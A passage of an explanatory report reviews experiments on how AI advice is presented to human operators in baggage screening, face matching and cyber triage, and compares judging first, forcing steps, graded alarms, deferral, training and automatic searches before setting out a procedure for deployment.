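Eight machines in two unconnected chains of four have six connections, so the number of loops is 6 − 8 + 2, or 0. Adding one connection between the chains gives 7 − 8 + 1, still 0. Adding a second gives 8 − 8 + 1, or one loop. Persistent homology, the technique Bailey mentions, detects such patterns at different scales and gives more weight to those that persist.

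Bailey founded DataField Intelligence and specializes in graph and network methods, so may benefit commercially if agencies adopt this approach. The column presents no experiment in which structural warnings helped operators. Bailey acknowledges that the methods don't suit every problem and that some tasks are simple classification. Deciding whether a single PDF contains malware is probably one of those tasks.

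The Sandia result supports part of the argument. Analysts there ignored the list of influential features and relied on the file and other tools. One of the main complaints was that the display didn't show what in the file had triggered each feature. That evidence would have been closer to what Bailey recommends, and more useful to an analyst who has to record why a file is malicious.

However, the Sandia team didn't need the explanation partly because they already had good evidence in other tools. They might not have opened a detailed evidence record in a separate program either. Such a record would probably be more useful to reviewers than to analysts during triage.

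Replaying a result can also give false reassurance. In the earlier malware example, the detector would be wrong about the packed remote-support tool however many times it repeated the score of 0.80. With language models, even repeating the result can be difficult, because the same prompt often produces different text. But a reviewer who has the original summary and the reports behind it can still check the summary against the reports.

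## Which ways of presenting AI advice work better?

In baggage screening, the best-supported alternative to explaining an alarm is to search every bag that the explosives detector flags, without asking the officer whether the alarm is right. Others change when or how people see the AI's advice. Several of these have helped people reject wrong advice, but people often rejected more correct advice too, so overall accuracy seldom improved.

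### Judging first

Howard and colleagues found that seeing a label before comparing two faces changed how readily people called them the same. If operators answer before seeing the AI's advice, the AI can't have influenced that first answer. However, they may then defend their answer when the AI rightly contradicts it.

Both Facewise displays asked officers to judge before seeing the AI's answer. Salehi and colleagues wrote that they chose this order because their earlier work had found that it increased accuracy. However, the paper they cite is weak support for this. The abstract of *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task* (Salehi, Chiou and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of how often a system should pass cases to a person. The Facewise experiment can't show whether judging first helps, because nobody in it saw the AI's answer first.

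In a more direct test, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) gave 160 trainee teachers AI-written advice on classroom problems, half of it misleading. Some made their own judgment before seeing the advice, and the others saw the advice first. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for those who judged first. If 50% of the advice-first group were right, for example, about 66% of the judge-first group would be. When the advice was good, judging first seemed to lower the odds slightly (an odds ratio of 0.82), though this could be chance. If both estimates are correct, and half of the advice-first group were right in each case, judging first raises overall accuracy only when more than about 24% of the advice is misleading.

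The pattern was different for face matching. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested 86 members of the public with a system that was 92.5% accurate. For some pairs of faces, people saw the system's answer immediately. For others, they answered first, saw the system's answer only if it disagreed, and could then change their own. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

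| | Answer shown at once | Judged first, told only of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled the AI when it was right | 6% | 4% |
| Ended up agreeing with the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not significant, but the other two were, and both were the reverse of what judging first is supposed to achieve. In about a quarter of the cases when the AI was wrong, people had independently made the same mistake, so they saw no disagreement and had no reason to look again. People who did see wrong advice usually rejected it, as Kokje and colleagues emphasise, but an impostor whom both the officer and the system accept still gets through. Each person saw only three wrong answers in each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

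Judging first adds only a modest amount of time if people reconsider only disagreements, which arose for about 15% of the pairs. It therefore suits identity checks, where the officer is already looking at the traveller, and casework, where an analyst can write down a view before reading the AI's. There is less support for it in baggage screening. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) reports three experiments in which people looked for knives in X-ray images with the help of a 93% reliable aid. The timing of the aid's advice made little difference, and people performed about as well as if they had deferred to the aid half the time at random.

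### Making people stop and think

Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, which uses steps that interrupt quick acceptance of an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

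Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. Results did not differ significantly among these three forcing steps, so the table combines them. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
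| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps reduced overreliance but didn't improve overall accuracy. The extra correct answers when the AI was wrong should have raised the overall score by nearly five points. The score rose by only one, so people must have done about five points worse when the AI was right. On these rough figures, a forcing step would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about 21% of the time.

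People who enjoy mental effort benefited more. When they also had to choose the best replacement, their accuracy in cases where the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. The rise among other people was small enough to be due to chance.

Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest, on 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and 210 people correcting text. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. But a research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that showing a complete solution has worked better than showing part of one. It also describes an experiment in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people assessing whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

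A 30-second wait per case would add more than eight hours over 1,000 cases, and it is twice the time many airports allow for examining an X-ray image. An incident handler could accept that delay before disconnecting a server, because disconnections are rare and may disrupt vital services.

### Confidence and graded alarms

A graded alarm tells the operator how sure the system is, so that the operator can spend more effort on doubtful cases. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared three ways of presenting advice in a simulated subway checkpoint:

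- a binary alarm, "Danger" or "Safe"
- a four-level alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe"
- automatic clearing, which hid the images that the system considered safe and left people to check the rest.

Zhou recruited 21 graduate students and analysed data from 18, six at each level of system reliability (70%, 80% or 90%). Each student saw 100 images with each type of advice, had nine seconds per image and knew how reliable the system was. Thirty per cent of the images contained a prohibited item.

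| Reliability | Sensitivity (d') of the system alone | Approximate d' of people with the binary alarm | Prohibited items hidden by automatic clearing, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.79 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.37 | 6 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3 |

At 90% reliability, users' detection sensitivity (d') was 1.87 with the four-level alarm, significantly lower than with the binary alarm and well below the system's own d'. The two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability, so Zhou's advice to use graded alarms with less reliable systems goes beyond what the performance results support.

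The four-level alarm gave people more information, which they should have been able to use. At 90% reliability, the system would miss three prohibited items in 100 bags. On average, two of those would be among the nine bags marked "Possible safe" and one among the 57 marked "Safe", so people could have found most of the misses by carefully checking just those nine bags. Zhou suggests that the additional messages instead caused confusion and stress.

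Six people per group is a very small sample. Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the system, which may make people's contribution look better than it was. The other two exclusions aren't explained. Zhou compared automatic clearing with the alarms only on trust ratings. At 90% reliability, people rated automatic clearing the most reliable of the three, although it would still have hidden one prohibited item in ten.

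Graded alarms didn't significantly change response times. They may suit cyber triage better than baggage screening, because handlers can queue doubtful alerts and return to them. But an agency would have to check that the grades lead handlers to the right alerts, because people made little use of similarity scores when matching faces.

### Showing information only when it matters

Another way to save time is to show advice or explanations only for some cases. Either the operator or the system can choose which.

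Letting people choose made no difference to overall accuracy in the other two experiments by Kokje and colleagues. In one, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer, and did so for 27% of the pairs. They tended to follow the answers they asked for, right or wrong. By not asking, they avoided some bad advice but also missed good advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

In the other study, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could also ask for a similarity score. They asked in 20% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 12% of the cases where it was right, which suggests they had some sense of when to doubt it. But the AI was rarely wrong, so it was still right in about 88% of the cases where they asked. People agreed with the AI less often after asking, so most of their extra disagreement was with correct answers.

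The Sandia team found that analysts in the field hardly ever opened on-request explanations. In the baggage experiment by Wang and colleagues, such explanations increased trust but not accuracy.

If the system chooses, it needs a good indication of when it might be wrong. The face-matching systems in earlier experiments made most of their mistakes close to the threshold, so software could warn officers about those cases without showing a score for every traveller. But a warning may not be enough. Buçinca and colleagues tested a display that showed the AI's confidence only when that confidence was low, and people did no better with it than with the ordinary explanation.

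The system can instead hand its uncertain cases over to people entirely. In a 2021 experiment, Salehi and colleagues found that when a face-matching system deferred more cases to people, sensitivity and workload rose, while people processed fewer cases and trusted the AI less. Deferral suits identity checks with a staffed desk behind the machines, as long as there are enough officers to take the extra cases. It can't catch errors in cases where the system is confident.

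### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which would give people evidence for and against the possibilities they are considering instead of recommending an answer. For example, an analyst who suspects that one of two groups is planning an attack would see which reports support or contradict each possibility, but would have to make the judgement without a recommendation to accept or reject.

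An experiment on emergency calls supports removing the recommendation, but it did not test balanced evidence. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Some saw advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag for risk of violence.

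People who worked without AI showed no significant bias. When clinicians received the biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. When they received flags from the same model instead, neither difference was significant. Participants who weren't clinicians showed the same pattern.

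The flags may have worked largely because people ignored them. Non-experts did not significantly follow either model's flags, so they would have gained little from good advice. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's, which is more encouraging. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it recommended calling the police so often.

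ContextBuddy, the cyber tool that showed evidence for and against each type of attack, is closer to Miller's proposal, but its test didn't isolate the effect of that evidence.

Weighing evidence for several possibilities takes longer than accepting or rejecting one answer, so this approach is better suited to intelligence analysis, immigration cases and complex cyber incidents than to checkpoints. The system also has to select the evidence, and it could leave out a crucial report, just as a summary can.

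### Training with feedback on errors

Training can teach operators where a system fails, so they don't need an explanation each time. It takes them away from the job for a while but doesn't add seconds to every case. An hour of training takes as much of an officer's time as reading 1,200 three-second explanations, which makes training attractive for baggage screening and identity checks.

Feedback alone may lead people to rely too much on an AI. In a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, described by Kokje and colleagues, people matched faces with an AI's help and learned after each pair whether they had been right. Repeatedly receiving correct advice made them rely on the AI more. If a system is right 95% of the time, realistic practice will mostly teach officers to accept its answers. Trainers should therefore include many more of the system's errors than officers would see at work, alongside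 similar cases it got right, so that officers learn to tell them apart.

Telling officers how accurate an AI is can change how often they accept its advice, but may not help them recognise which advice is wrong. In another experiment by Kokje and others, people followed the same AI more often when the researchers claimed it was more accurate.

The argument for training is stronger than the evidence that it works. Among the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, those with feedback had better results, but they also differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the difference. Practice also helps with some tasks more than others. Computer-based training greatly improves officers' ability to recognise bombs, but a study of passport officers suggests that neither training nor experience improves face matching much. Officers may therefore learn how a face-matching system fails and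 still be unable to correct its mistakes.

### Leaving the decision to the machine

If officers often dismiss correct alarms, the agency can stop letting them dismiss alarms. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) tested this with screeners at two international airports, comparing screening without a detector, with a detector whose alarms the screener could dismiss on screen, and with a detector whose alarms were final.

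Final alarms led to the best detection of explosives and slightly more false alarms, an increase the researchers considered acceptable in practice. The advisory version helped screeners with less than a year's experience find both complete bombs and bare explosives, which lack a detonator and wires and can look like harmless organic material. Experienced screeners already found complete bombs well, so it helped them only with bare explosives.

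CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes a later experiment in which screeners could dismiss a simulated detector's alarms. The detector flagged 86% of explosives and 20% of harmless bags, and screeners ignored about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives. Across three versions of the detector, the share of alarms they accepted was close to the share that were correct. They accepted about 30% when three in ten were correct and 48% when half were.

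Correct alarms are much rarer at a real checkpoint. If 20 of 1,000 bags contained simulated explosives, the same detector would flag 17 of them and 196 harmless bags, so only 8% of alarms would be correct. If fewer than half the alarms are correct, CASRA recommends telling officers to send every flagged bag for a search, or having the machine send those bags automatically. Even with a detector that flagged 80% of explosives and only 5% of harmless bags, about one alarm in four would be correct.

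Automatic searches are practical only if there are few enough of them. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of bags, but cites simulations in which airports could resolve alarms on 5% without more staff. Automatic searches are therefore feasible with newer scanners, but may not be with older ones.

An unnecessary search takes a few minutes, and the officer who opens the bag discovers the mistake, but nobody looks again at a bag the machine wrongly clears. The results from the two airports support automatic searches but not automatic clearing. In Zhou's simulation, automatic clearing would have missed prohibited items even at the highest reliability.

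Accountability is a common reason for keeping a person in charge. Passengers should be able to complain to someone who can fix a mistake, and US rules require human oversight of high-impact AI. But an officer's right to dismiss an alarm does little for accountability if the officer can't reliably tell whether it is correct. Managers can answer for the decision to search all flagged bags, and officers can still decide what to do about anything they find. The same approach wouldn't work for an app that flags people for agents to detain, because they would lose their liberty before anyone had checked the match.

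A stronger objection is that the machine can miss threats unfamiliar to it. An explosives detector isn't built to find knives, and CASRA notes that it misses some bombs that officers can recognise by eye. Officers should therefore keep inspecting every image, including for bombs, and be free to order searches when the machine hasn't raised an alarm. They would lose only the power to cancel its alarms. They might also search less carefully for explosives once they rely on the machine to find them, so the agency would need to keep testing them with simulated bombs that the detector misses.

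AI advice sometimes doesn't help. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found that 45 novices did worse overall with an 85% reliable aid than without it. The participants had to uncover each image piece by piece with a mouse, so the result may not apply to a normal display. It is still a reason to include a condition without AI in any trial.

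### A procedure before deployment

An agency could choose between these options in four steps.

1. **Name the decision.** Specify what the operator may do with the output, how long they have and what each kind of mistake costs. Then ask whether the operator should be making that decision at all. Screeners who could dismiss alarms ignored about half the correct ones on bare explosives, so a better explanation may be the wrong remedy.

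2. **Find the errors an explanation should expose.** Run the AI and a group of operators separately on the same cases, and look at the AI's mistakes. Some will be mistakes that operators also make, as happened with a quarter of the AI's errors in the face-matching experiment. Judging first won't expose those, so they need new evidence, such as a second document. Explanations have more to offer when operators could recognise the mistake but don't notice it.

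3. **Test with real operators.** Compare the proposed display with the plain output, with no AI and, where a wrong alarm costs little, with automatic action. Include new and experienced staff, because the explosives detector helped them with different things. Measure missed threats, false alarms and time, and don't assume that more information will help, since Zhou's students did worse with four alarm levels than with two when the system was 90% reliable.

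4. **Monitor use.** Record how often operators open explanations and overrule the AI, and plant test cases to find out whether they were right to. Logs of this kind revealed the lack of use at Sandia. Complaints and trust ratings are a poor guide to what to keep, because the people who trusted the AI most in Buçinca's experiment tended to do worst when it was wrong. Repeat the test after any major change to the software, the scanner or the threats, and remove the explanation if it no longer helps.
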